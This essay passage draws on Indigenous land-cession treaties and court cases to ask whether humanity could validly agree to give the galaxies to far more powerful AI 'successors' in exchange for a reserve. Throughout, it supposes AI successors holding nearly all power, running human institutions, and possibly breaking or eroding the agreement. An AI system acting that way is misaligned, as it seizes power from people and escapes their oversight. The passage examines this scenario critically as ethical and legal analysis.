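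The unconditional version removes the threat, and also the hunger if the successors keep supplying whatever humans need, but it doesn't prevent misunderstanding. A careful text and plenty of time would help both sides understand the text, but they might still have different ideas of what it means to give up land. European officials generally thought a cession transferred the holding, after which the old owners had no further say, while many Indigenous signatories thought they were giving newcomers permission to live on the land beside them and use some of what it provided. Similarly, humans who "accept that the successors take the rest" could easily mean that the successors may use the galaxies while humans keep some say over what happens there, and the successors might understand this as a sale.

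### Skilful bargains and shared land

Many Indigenous nations had some influence over the treaties they signed, even when the other side was more powerful. Porter criticizes an older habit of reading treaties as records of a doomed people, and describes a growing body of scholarship on how Indigenous leaders shaped them. The Sioux won the 1868 terms by fighting well, and their demand for $70 million showed that they understood their position. The Saugeen signed reluctantly, but they obtained a specific promise that their descendants could take to court. Some descendants of the leaders who signed the Robinson treaties of 1850, which cover land north of Lakes Huron and Superior, credit them with keeping their nation in its homeland.

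Indigenous nations still bargain with governments over land. In 1975 the Cree and Inuit reached the James Bay agreement with governments that wanted hydroelectric power from rivers on Cree and Inuit land. Porter recounts how they used the courts and the media when Canada needed something from them. The Nisga'a of British Columbia, who went to court in 1969, eventually secured self-government and control of about 2,000 square kilometres. Humans would have this kind of leverage only while the successors wanted something that was easier to get by agreement.

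A skilful bargain can still be a coerced one, as when a prisoner talks his captor into a smaller ransom. But skill can improve the terms and put useful promises on record, so humans have good reason to bargain hard even if they think nothing they sign could be fully valid.

Reading treaties as sharing agreements goes further, because it changes what the parties agreed to. Porter says that Indigenous nations understood treaties as "living" documents that needed renewal, often had a sacred dimension, and built on traditions of alliance and trade older than contact with Europeans. The Yellowhead Institute's *Spectrum of Consent*, part of a report on Indigenous land rights in Canada, similarly describes consent as "an ongoing condition resting on good relations." On this view, a signature begins a relationship that both sides have to maintain, and a stronger party that neglects it can't rely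 on the signature alone.

This reading suits a council at which people exchanged wampum, the woven shell belts that recorded alliances, and talked about protecting one another. It is hard to apply to the Black Hills agreement, where commissioners brought a finished text requiring the Sioux to give up their rights in exchange for food. The reading also works only if both sides accept it. If only humans saw the reserve agreement as a relationship that needed renewal, the successors would presumably keep acting as owners, and humans could do little about it.

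### Why a people might uphold a treaty it was pressed to sign

A treaty made under pressure may still contain the only promises the stronger party ever made. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation, the descendants of the 1836 signatories, sued Canada and Ontario for failing to protect their land as Bond Head had promised. They asked for $80 billion for this failure and for the Crown's conduct in later negotiations. They say the failure compelled them to give up most of the peninsula in a second treaty in 1854, but the Court of Appeal for Ontario notes that they don't ask to invalidate that treaty either. If the 1836 agreement had been void from the start, as coerced treaties between states are under Article 52, its promise of protection would have had no force. Coyle adds that many nations attach great constitutional and symbolic importance to their treaties, so it would be wrong to make them renounce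 the treaties to get any remedy.

A treaty can also be valuable because the stronger party, by signing it, recognized the other as a nation. Māori have appealed to the Treaty of Waitangi in petitions, protests and lawsuits since the nineteenth century, usually relying on the Māori text. In November 2024 tens of thousands of people marched on New Zealand's parliament to oppose a bill that would have redefined the treaty's principles, and parliament voted it down the following April. The marchers were defending the agreement as their ancestors had understood it, rather than accepting what the Crown thought it had gained.

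The Sioux similarly uphold the treaty of 1868 and reject the agreement of 1876. Perez (2026) reported in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* that by June 2026 all nine tribal nations in the state had voted to support drafting a law that would return federal land in the Black Hills. According to Native News Online's *Black Hills Not for sale*, the proposal would leave private property alone and wouldn't settle or change their claims under the 1868 treaty. The tribes could regain some of the land without conceding that anyone had ever bought it.

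Humans might want to do the same, holding the successors to the boundary while denying that their own surrender of the galaxies was valid. The successors could answer, as Austin might have answered Loral, that nobody can keep the benefits of a bargain and reject its burdens. The Sioux have a good reply because they have left the money untouched for more than forty years. Humans would find it harder to show that they had rejected the bargain, because they would have to turn down the place where they live.

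## What happened to the reserved lands after the treaties

A nation that had signed a land-cession treaty could seldom make the stronger government respect the land the nation had kept, so how much it still held decades later depended on what that government did. Humans in a reserve would depend on the successors in the same way. The United States and Canada broke many of their treaty promises, and their courts enforced some of them much later.

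### A treaty that Congress could override

In the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the United States reserved land in what is now Oklahoma for the Kiowa and Comanche. The Plains Apache joined them under a separate treaty. Article 12 made any later cession invalid unless three-fourths of the adult men on the reservation signed it. The Sioux obtained the same safeguard the next year. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could override this requirement.

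In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest, about two million acres, to the government for $2 million. The local Indian agent certified that there were 562 adult men, and on that count 456 signatures were enough. The Interior Department later checked a payment roll from early 1893 and counted 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short, or 87 short if men could sign at 18. The agreement also gave land to several outsiders, including the agent. The tribes said that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, while the written agreement provided about a dollar. In 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress to reject it.

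Congress approved the agreement in 1900. It removed the agent's land and added some common grazing land without asking the tribes, and it put the measure in an act whose title mentioned only a different reservation, in Idaho. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, but the president opened the land to settlers while the case was still on appeal.

The Court never decided whether the signatures were fraudulent or too few, because it held that neither would matter. Congress could override a treaty with an Indian nation by passing a law, as it could with a foreign treaty. Congress had a moral duty to act in good faith, but judges had to presume that it had done so. If Congress had injured the tribes, they would have to ask Congress for redress. The Court described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property.

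One of the Court's reasons was that Congress might need to divide the land in an emergency, and a rule requiring the owners' consent could prevent that. Another came from an earlier case about the tribes' dependence on the government. "From their very weakness and helplessness", which the Court admitted was largely the government's doing, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power." By this reasoning, the government could weaken a nation, owe it protection because it was weak, and so gain power over its land. Successors who guarded a human reserve could likewise argue that they had to manage it for humanity's own good, an excuse much like the one Hobbes allowed a sovereign.

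### How the land was lost

Congress had already been breaking up reservations for years. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, officials divided a reservation into plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres, for its members, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. They declared the remaining land "surplus" and offered it for sale. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years. After that, as the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* explains, the owner got full title and could sell to anyone.

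Tribal holdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when allotment ended. The encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act* gives 52 million for the later year, which fits the National Library of Medicine's estimate that 86 million acres passed to other owners. By either figure, the nations lost more than 60 percent of their land, although the government allotted only 118 of 213 reservations. The Kiowa lost over 90 percent of theirs, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). In 1955 a federal commission awarded the Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache $2 million for land the United States had taken illegally.

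Well-meaning reformers in the eastern states supported the policy because they hoped private plots would turn Native Americans into self-sufficient farmers, while western settlers wanted more land. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* notes that the plots produced few farmers and that swindlers took some of the plots. But many losses came from ordinary sales by owners who had a legal right to sell. A human reserve could disappear the same way, without anyone crossing its boundary by force, if the successors gave each person a private share and then offered to buy it.

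The losses also make it less reassuring that a reserve would take up only a small share of the successors' resources. In 1887 the reserved lands made up about 7 percent of the contiguous United States, and the country could have prospered without them. But individual settlers, railroads and oil companies wanted specific pieces. A single successor that cared about its total resources might not bother to take the Solar System, but if there were billions of successors with separate projects, those nearest the boundary could gain a lot by moving it.

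### Reading a treaty as the weaker side understood it

American and Canadian courts have developed special rules, called the canons of construction, for interpreting these treaties. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court said that judges should read a treaty's words as Indians would naturally have understood them, rather than by their technical meaning to lawyers. Courts also resolve ambiguities in favour of the Indigenous side. In the United States, they will not find that Congress has ended a reservation or a treaty right unless Congress has clearly said so.

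These rules partly correct for how the treaties were made, since the government's negotiators usually wrote the text and could have prevented most ambiguities. If the successors' courts followed the same rules, a promise to "stay out" of the Solar System would rule out watching people from inside it, provided humans had understood the promise that way.

But the canons apply only when there is some doubt about a text's meaning. *Lone Wolf* came four years after *Jones v. Meehan*, and the canon didn't help the Kiowa because nobody doubted what Article 12 or the act of 1900 meant. In the Canadian case *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule*, Jamal (2024) adds that a generous reading can't go beyond what is "possible or realistic".

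### The Creek reservation

The Creek Nation gave up its homelands in Georgia and Alabama under a treaty of 1832, in exchange for land further west that the United States "solemnly guarantied". The Creek refused when federal commissioners later asked them to cede that land. In 1901 they agreed instead to allotment, which divided the land into individually owned plots. Owners then sold their plots or lost them, sometimes through sham guardianship proceedings that Oklahoma's courts allowed. A century later most people living there weren't Creek, the area included most of Tulsa, and Oklahoma had long prosecuted crimes there as if no reservation existed.

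Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation whom Oklahoma had convicted of serious sexual offences, argued that the state had no power to try him because federal law reserves major crimes by Native Americans on a reservation for federal courts. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *McGirt v. Oklahoma*). Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) that only Congress can end a reservation. Congress had let people sell plots, which changed who owned the land but not which government had authority over it. No statute had ended the Creek reservation, so it still existed.

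Oklahoma cited its long practice, officials' statements that the reservation would soon be gone, and the number of settlers. Gorsuch replied that letting enough illegal prosecutions and fraudulent sales abolish a reservation would be "the rule of the strong, not the rule of law."

The Creek regained less than this language might suggest. Nobody had to give back property, and the ruling directly settled only who could prosecute certain crimes. Citing *Lone Wolf*, Gorsuch also reaffirmed that Congress may break its own treaties as long as it says so. EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that the Court has never overturned that decision, though later rulings have limited Congress's power over property. The Black Hills award of 1980 is an example.

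Courts soon narrowed *McGirt*'s practical effect. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest criminal court held that the ruling didn't undo final convictions. The Supreme Court's membership had also changed. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with the majority, died ten weeks after *McGirt*, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), with the Creek treaties and the canons unchanged, Barrett and the four *McGirt* dissenters held that Oklahoma may also prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on a reservation. Most lawyers had thought that only the federal government could do so. Gorsuch dissented.

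### Four dollars a year

In 1850 the Anishinaabe of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded their territories to the Crown in the two Robinson treaties. They kept reserves and hunting and fishing rights, and the Crown promised them a yearly payment forever, which at first came to less than $2 a person. The payment was to rise if the ceded land produced enough revenue for the Crown to increase it without a loss, but the amount per person was not to exceed £1, then about $4, or "such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". The Crown raised the payment to $4 in 1875 and has kept it there since, while governments collected revenue from the land's resources.

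The wording about Her Majesty's pleasure could mean that the Crown alone decided whether to pay more than $4. Jamal, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada, read the clause alongside what the Anishinaabe expected from a treaty, including reciprocity and regular renewal. On this reading, the Crown doesn't have to pay any particular sum above $4, but it must consider from time to time whether it can pay more, decide honourably, and let courts review its decision. The Crown had done none of this for almost 150 years, which left the Anishinaabe with "an empty shell of a treaty promise".

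The Anishinaabe lost on some points. The Supreme Court rejected the trial judge's finding that the $4 limit applied only to what individuals received, which would have left the payment to each nation as a whole without a limit. It also held that the Crown had no duty to put the Anishinaabe's interests above everyone else's when it set the payment.

The Lake Huron nations had already settled their claims over past breaches for $10 billion in 2023. The Lake Superior nations, which had claimed $126 billion, according to the law firm Fasken's *Restoule decision finds the Crown breached its promise* (2024), still had no settlement. Indigenous Watchdog's *Actions and Commitments* quotes the Supreme Court's remark that the Crown had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'." But the Court also thought judges shouldn't make a decision the treaty had left to the Crown. It gave the two sides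 six months to negotiate. If they couldn't agree, the Crown would set the compensation, and a court would check whether it had acted honourably.

According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), Canada and Ontario together offered $3 billion, and the First Nations asked for $35.7 billion. In January 2025 the two governments set the amount at $3.6 billion. Justice Hennessy ruled in February 2026 that this was "within the range of honourable results" and left it unchanged. Before that ruling, Whitesand First Nation's *Robinson-Superior Treaty of 1850 Annuity Augmentation Claim* explained that Whitesand and other plaintiffs considered the sum far too small.

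So the party that had broken the promise chose what to pay for breaking it, within limits its own courts enforced. This was still much better than what the Kiowa could get in 1903, when the Supreme Court refused to examine Congress's motives.

The Anishinaabe could win partly because the Robinson treaties contained a clause about raising the payment. Most other treaties fixed the sum. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in Alberta still receives $5 a person under Treaty 8 of 1899. *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the nation sued in July and that its chief says the signatories expected the benefits to keep their value. Several other nations have brought similar claims, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Without a clause about raising the payment, they will have to persuade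 courts that their treaties promised more than the stated sum. A reserve agreement would need to define the humans' share so that it didn't shrink as circumstances changed, for example by promising a quantity of energy rather than a sum of money.

Other Canadian cases from 2026 show how long performance can take even after governments have accepted a duty or courts have found one:

- In September the Federal Court ordered Canada to pay the Opaskwayak Cree Nation $27 million for harm from a hydroelectric dam built in the 1960s. The government had approved the dam without making sure that anyone would limit the damage to the Cree way of life or pay for it (Buffie (2026), in *Federal Court awards OCN $27M, 62 years after construction of hydro dam*).
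- A group of First Nations in Manitoba had signed an agreement to make up for land that Canada owed them under old treaties. A federal judge found that Canada had gone on to "shirk its responsibilities" under the new agreement too (Shebahkeget (2026), in *‘This is not reconciliation,’ judge says, scolding Canada for dragging feet*).
- In October the Six Nations of the Grand River finally got to trial, after three decades, over the loss of land that the Crown set aside for them in 1784 (Turtle Island News' *Wait over for day in court* (2026)).

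### Whose courts these are

In each of these cases, the weaker side had to use the stronger side's courts, and the stronger side decided who could use them. The Sioux could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a law allowing it. From 1927 to 1951, it was an offence in Canada to raise money for Indigenous land claims without the government's permission. The Anishinaabe could sue over promises from 1850 partly because Ontario's legislature had set no deadline for treaty claims. When it set new deadlines for lawsuits in 2002, it expressly exempted treaty claims.

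A government can take back what it grants in this way. Congress could end the Creek reservation with one clearly worded statute. Canada would find this harder because its constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, a change the Yellowhead Institute credits to Indigenous resistance. But Canadian governments may still limit a treaty right if they can justify doing so to a court, and Canada's own legislatures can amend the constitution.

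The canons still restrain governments because they make it harder to break a promise quietly. Gorsuch points out that passing a law in Congress is deliberately difficult. Legislators who want to end a reservation might therefore let it erode and hope that judges will declare it ended. If judges insist on a clear statute, someone has to propose the breach in public and find a majority for it. This protection requires that the stronger side be divided and that its judges not answer to the people who want the land. Successors that all shared one set of goals could pass the necessary statute immediately.

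A government may also have selfish reasons to uphold a treaty. Ontario's claim to much of its land rests on cessions like the Robinson treaties, so it can hardly dismiss them as worthless. Successors might similarly cite humanity's agreement when dividing the galaxies among themselves. They would then have some reason to keep their side of it, but only while their own claims were open to dispute.

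### Two lessons that seem to conflict

The acreage figures and the 150 years for which the Crown ignored its promise to the Anishinaabe show that a written guarantee isn't enough when people on a much stronger side want what it protects. But the guarantees may still have made a difference. Nearly half of the reservations escaped allotment, and 48 million acres remained. We don't know how much the same nations would have kept without treaties.

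More hopefully, even a flawed treaty gives the weaker side a claim it can press later. The Lake Huron nations' $10 billion settlement is good evidence for this. The signatories' descendants could point to a specific clause, and the Crown couldn't deny having agreed to it. Humans would therefore want precise promises in the text even if they signed under duress.

But a treaty isn't the only possible source of a claim. Six of the twelve Lake Superior nations maintain that they never gave up title to their land. In New Brunswick, the Wolastoqey nations are suing for recognition of title to land that they say they never ceded. It is unclear how much they can recover. On 28 May the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in their case, which left open nationally whether such title can prevail over private ownership (St.Pierre 2026, *Supreme Court silence leaves questions lingering over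 Aboriginal title and private property*). If nations that never signed can have claims too, signing a flawed treaty has a drawback, because it records the signer's surrender as well as the other side's promises, and courts may enforce both.

The cases we hear about are also the more successful ones. A nation can sue in 2001 over a promise from 1850 only if it still exists, remembers the promise and has access to a court. The people who received $4 a year for most of that time died without a remedy. A treaty therefore helps most when a people can outlast the period in which the stronger side ignores it, and humans in a reserve would depend on the successors to survive that period too.

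### Where the comparison breaks down

Indigenous people and settlers were all human, and the legal distinctions between them became less sharp over time. They intermarried, and Indigenous people became citizens, voters, lawyers and judges. Michelle O'Bonsawin, an Abenaki jurist who joined the Supreme Court of Canada in 2022, helped decide *Restoule*. Shared humanity did not guarantee fair treatment, though. In *Lone Wolf*, the US Supreme Court quoted an earlier opinion that called Native Americans "an ignorant and dependent race". Humans might never be able to serve on the successors' courts, or even follow the arguments made there, but successors would at least not need to take human land to live on, as many settlers did.

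The views of human governments also change as their members die or lose elections. This helped the Anishinaabe, whose claim came before judges with very different views from those of 1875. It hurt the Kiowa when a later Congress overrode their treaty in 1900, and it hurt the Creek when a single seat changed hands. Successors might live indefinitely and keep the same values. If they sincerely valued keeping their word, humans could rely on them more than anyone could rely on Congress. But if they didn't, humans would have no reason to expect a more sympathetic generation to replace them.

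Outside opinion also put some pressure on these governments. The Yellowhead Institute says countries adopted the idea of free, prior and informed consent in a United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, while Canada tried to persuade them that consulting a community is effectively the same as getting its consent. Canada felt it had to make that case to other countries, but successors who held nearly all the power would only have each other to persuade.

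The nations also started from a stronger position than humans would. They had lived on the land they ceded, so they could show what they had lost and ask a court to put a price on it. Humans would be giving up galaxies where they had never lived. If the successors broke the agreement, humans could describe what had happened to the Solar System, but they would struggle to prove what they had given up in exchange for it.

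## Who could agree for humanity, and when

Much of what went wrong in the land cessions happened before anyone signed. Government commissioners chose whom to talk to, brought the text with them and decided how long the talks would last. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a standard meant to prevent this, the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which states should obtain a people's "free, prior and informed consent". The standard is a useful test for a reserve offer because it is based on the premise that one side is much stronger, and sets out what that side must do for an agreement to count anyway.

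### Free, prior and informed

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples passed by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. It isn't a treaty, so it doesn't bind states by itself. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2018), which advises the Human Rights Council, has studied what "free, prior and informed" consent requires. Consent isn't free if the other side intimidates or manipulates people, or picks their representatives. It is prior if they can deliberate at their own pace before anyone settles the plan, and informed if they get accurate information in a form they can use.

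Whether a people may also say no is disputed, partly because the wording that the United Nations (2007) adopted varies between articles. Under Article 10, "No relocation shall take place without the free, prior and informed consent" of those who would have to move. Articles 19 and 32, on new laws and on projects that affect Indigenous land, only require states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Canada reads this as a duty to try to obtain consent. Critics reply that if a project goes ahead whatever people answer, the state has asked for their opinion rather than their consent.

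James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position in 2009. He denied that Article 19 creates a general veto, but thought that when a measure would seriously and directly affect a people's lives or territory, there is a strong presumption against going ahead without their agreement. In some cases, he added, the presumption becomes a prohibition.

On Anaya's scale, an Earth-only reserve that required settlers to leave Mars would need their consent. The loss of the galaxies is harder to place on that scale, because it would be enormous and permanent but wouldn't affect anyone's home. The unconditional version of the offer, in which the successors take the rest whatever humans say, resembles Canada's reading, and the reply made by critics of that reading also applies to the offer.

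### Twenty signatures at New Echota

In 1835 it was easy to tell who spoke for the Cherokee, because they had a written constitution, an elected council and a principal chief, John Ross. The United States wanted their land in Georgia and the neighbouring states, and Georgia was already giving Cherokee farms to its own citizens by lottery. When Ross and the council rejected the American terms, the commissioner John Schermerhorn called a separate meeting at New Echota, the former Cherokee capital. He gave notice that he would count anyone who stayed away as agreeing.

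A few hundred of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee came. On 29 December about twenty men signed away all the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The council had authorised none of them, and Cherokee law punished unauthorised land sales with death. Ross collected more than 15,000 names on a petition against the treaty. The Senate ratified it anyway, by one vote more than the required two-thirds. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokee who had stayed and forced them west. Perhaps 4,000 people died in the camps and on the journey.

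Elias Boudinot, a newspaper editor who had signed the Treaty of New Echota, argued in 1837 that when most people don't understand their situation, a minority may do what the majority would do if it did. He may have been right that the Cherokee could not hold out in Georgia. But a person has no right to sell a neighbour's house without permission, even at an excellent price and even if he is certain the neighbour would agree if he knew the market. Authority to sign a treaty likewise comes from the people it binds, and correctly predicting what they would want does not confer it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties follows the same principle. Under Article 8, an unauthorised person's signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

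The successors could easily find people like Boudinot to sign an agreement. Among eight billion people, many would sincerely believe that resistance was hopeless and the terms generous, and the successors could choose to negotiate with them. These signers' lack of authority to agree for everyone else would have nothing to do with pressure, so the unconditional version could have this defect as easily as the threat version.

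### Consent under another's authority

In 1965 Britain negotiated with the recognised leaders of Mauritius, then a British colony seeking independence. Britain wanted to keep the Chagos Archipelago, which it had governed as part of Mauritius, so that the United States could build a military base there. A briefing note for Prime Minister Harold Wilson's meeting with the Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, advised Wilson "to frighten him with hope". Wilson told Ramgoolam that Britain could detach the islands with or without his agreement. The Mauritian ministers agreed in return for £3 million and several promises, including one to hand the islands back when Britain no longer needed them for defence.

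The International Court of Justice reviewed the detachment in a 2019 advisory opinion. It held that there could be no international agreement when the party said to have ceded the territory was under the other party's authority. The judges said that consent given in such a situation required "heightened scrutiny", and they concluded that the detachment was not based on "the free and genuine expression of the will of the people concerned". By 13 votes to 1, they said Britain was obliged to end its administration of the islands as quickly as possible.

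The relationship between the two sides was enough to make the judges suspicious of the consent. They did not have to find that Wilson had threatened anyone with force, as Article 52 would have required, or work out what Ramgoolam feared. Their reasoning is the best legal support for doubting consent in the silent-power version, where nobody makes a threat either.

But Britain had authority over Mauritius as well as greater power. It made Mauritius's laws and could redraw its borders by order. A small country next to a superpower is weak without being under its authority, and the opinion gives no reason to discount every treaty such a country signs. Much would therefore depend on what the successors were doing before they made their offer. If they already ran the courts, the ministries and the police, a human government that accepted the reserve would be in Ramgoolam's position. The comparison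 would be weaker if they had grown powerful somewhere else and left human institutions alone.

Britain's promises lasted better than the cession. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal held that Britain's 1965 undertakings were binding, partly because Britain had kept repeating them after Mauritius became independent. Locke would have expected roughly this one-sided result.

### The islanders

The Court asked about the will of the people of Mauritius as a whole. The Chagossians, who lived on the islands, had no say in 1965, and Britain evicted as many as 2,000 of them in the 1960s and 1970s, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026).

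Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025 that recognises Mauritian sovereignty over the whole Chagos archipelago. Britain would lease back Diego Garcia, where the base is, for at least 99 years at £120 million or more a year. Mauritius could resettle every island except Diego Garcia. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) describes the aim as replacing a colonial arrangement with one founded on Mauritian consent, but Chagossians were again not a party to the treaty.

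Parliament asked Chagossians for their views only after the treaty with Mauritius had been signed. In Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill Debate* (2026), Lord De Mauley says that party whips requested a short inquiry on 11 November 2025, almost six months after the signing. The inquiry reported within about five weeks. The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Chagossian views on the Agreement with Mauritius concerning the Chagos Archipelago* lists as a key finding that Chagossians feel sidelined and want to be at the centre of decisions about their homeland.

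It is less clear what the Chagossians would have said. FOTBOT's *Whitestone Insight endorses landmark Chagos Islands sovereignty poll* reports that 99.2 percent of respondents supported self-determination and remaining British. But respondents chose whether to take part, and a campaign group published the result. Olivier Bancoult, who leads a large group of Chagossians in Mauritius, has supported the treaty. A British minister also pointed to a wide range of views when answering a question in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Chagos Islands* (2026). This disagreement is a reason to ask Chagossians properly, and it doesn't entitle either government to answer for them.

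A witness told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UN's committee on racial discrimination had focused on "internal" self-determination, meaning access to rights of political participation. Those rights don't include deciding who owns the islands, but they are more than anyone gave the Chagossians before the treaty.

Some Chagossians have tried to return without waiting. Misley Mandarin and three companions landed on one of the outer islands, and the British authorities served them with removal notices. In March 2026 the territory's Supreme Court quashed the notices and struck down the rule that denied Chagossians a right to live there (No5's *Chagossian claimants successful in their judicial review claim*, 2026). In November an appeal court reversed that decision and upheld the notices (Le Mauricien's *Chagos : l’heure des décisions*).

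The treaty is still not in force. President Trump turned against it in January 2026, and the British bill to implement it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in May. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said in September that Britain could not proceed without American support. In early November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham and his Mauritian counterpart Navin Ramgoolam, the son of the premier who gave way in 1965, agreed to work on a shared plan. The first deadline is December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026), but Mauritius Times' *Chagos* (2026) notes that neither government has promised ratification by then.

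So even if Mauritius now consents freely and so settles its own complaint against Britain, the islanders can still have a complaint against both countries. Similarly, a body that spoke for humanity could give up the home of a few thousand people living on Mars by accepting an Earth-only reserve that suited everyone else.

### Is there anyone who could sign?

No existing institution can bind all human beings. The UN General Assembly mostly makes recommendations, and it gives each state one vote, so states with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but only to keep the peace, and any of its five permanent members can block them. A treaty binds only the states that join it.

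The nearest precedent is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which declares that rights in the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act." The International Seabed Authority licenses mining there. States have therefore already created an office that acts for humanity in at least one matter, though the United States has never joined the convention. The same article says that nobody may sell or give away the resources as such, so the Authority can let companies dig up nodules but can't hand over the seabed itself.

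Similarly, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to claim a celestial body as its territory. Governments that joined it have accepted that they own no territory beyond the Earth, so it would be odd for them to cede Andromeda. At most they could promise not to use it, which fits Hobbes's description of a right as a liberty that can be laid down.

States could create a new body with a wider mandate, but somebody would have to authorise it. Hobbes argues in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* that a multitude becomes one person when someone represents it, provided each member individually consents. Governments routinely fail this demanding test and still make treaties that most of us think their citizens ought to respect. But they can point to elections, courts and a shared history of living under common rules. A world assembly that existed only to answer the successors would have none of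 these, especially if the successors had suggested it.

### People who are outvoted

A referendum would be better than an assembly. There are about 5.8 billion adults in the world. If the reserve needed the support of three-quarters of them, the threshold in the Sioux and Kiowa treaties, about 4.35 billion would have to vote yes. That would prevent a small minority from agreeing on everyone's behalf, as happened at New Echota, but it could leave up to 1.45 billion people on the losing side.

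Locke thought a majority could bind everyone in a political society, but only because each member had agreed to join it. Nobody has joined a political society of all humans. The need for a single answer is a good argument for majority decisions about traffic rules and even peace treaties. A boundary in space also needs a single answer, since the successors can't both settle the galaxies and leave them empty. But the argument is weaker here, because the losers of this vote might never get another chance, while voters who lose an election can usually try again in a few years.

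A majority's authority also depends on what it is giving up. It can't waive anyone else's right not to be killed, but it could probably adopt a rule against launching starships, much as a country can close its border with a war zone. If everyone has an equal individual share of the reachable cosmos, a voter can give away only their own. If 80 percent voted to give theirs up, the other 20 percent would keep their claims to a fifth of the 4.13 billion reachable galaxies, about 826 million, and the successors could take only the rest. If humanity instead holds its claim jointly, a majority might be able to give away all of it, but only under rules that people had accepted before the vote.

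The successors could avoid much of this trouble by letting dissenters opt out. If they set aside one galaxy for every million people who voted no, 1.45 billion dissenters would get 1,450 galaxies, about one three-millionth of the galaxies the successors could reach. If the successors refused to give up even that much, they would find it hard to explain why they needed everyone's agreement but could spare nothing for those who withheld it.

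### People not yet born

Most of those who would live under the agreement can't vote on it because they haven't been born yet. Thomas Jefferson addressed this problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison, starting from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living." (Usufruct is a right to use something without using it up.) He reasoned that if no generation may bind the next, a law or debt should expire once most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead. He used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon to calculate that this would take 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19.

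Madison replied that some debts benefit the people who inherit them, such as debts incurred to repel a conquest. This is a good defence of signing in the threat and protection versions, where refusing might mean that there are no descendants. But it covers only what the emergency requires, so it doesn't support signing in the unconditional version. Humans keep the Solar System in that version whatever they say, and the living therefore have no urgent reason to give up their descendants' claims.

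Someone can owe their existence to an arrangement and still have a complaint about it, as a case Gregory Kavka described in 1982 shows. A couple who didn't plan to have children accept $50,000 from a slaveholder to conceive a child and hand it over. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the child would never have existed, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the contract acceptable. A defender of the reserve agreement might say that later generations can't complain, because different people would have been born if humans had settled the galaxies. Life in a reserve need not be anything like slavery, but Kavka's case shows that this defense is not enough.

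Jefferson's calculation might also give a very different result in a reserve. If the successors' medicine let people live for ten thousand years, the original voters could remain a majority for most of that time, as long as few children were born. The agreement would keep its popular basis, and the young would be a permanent minority under terms their elders had chosen.

A lease is one way to limit what the living give away. Mauritius has agreed to a long one, but at the end of it Diego Garcia would still be an island. A galaxy that the successors had taken apart could not come back in its original condition. Humans could still grant permission in stages, because nothing happens quickly at these distances. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, and a probe travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would need

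2.5 million ÷ 0.99 ≈ 2.525 million years

to get there. A radio signal sent up to 25,000 years after the launch would arrive before it. So the successors could launch at once, keeping galaxies within reach that cosmic expansion would otherwise carry away, while each human generation for the next 25,000 years decided whether to let the permission stand. At 80 percent of the speed of light, the window would be about 625,000 years. This works only if the probes obey the signal, and only the successors could make sure of that.

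### Terms that the other side explains

People regularly give valid consent to things they don't fully understand. A patient can't follow everything a surgeon knows, and Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent shouldn't require her to. She needs information relevant to her decision that she can assess, from someone who doesn't deceive or pressure her. If they are right, a gap in ability doesn't make informed consent impossible.

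But a surgeon is supposed to be on the patient's side, and other surgeons can check the advice. The successors would write the terms, explain them and benefit from humans' consent. Humans could verify some things, such as where the boundary lies, and could have a computer check a proof that the enforcement software meets its specification. They couldn't check what the successors would want in a thousand years, or whether the successors understood a word in the treaty differently, as the British did with kāwanatanga at Waitangi. They would be least able to judge the value of what they were giving up, because they might not be able to imagine what anyone would do with a galaxy.

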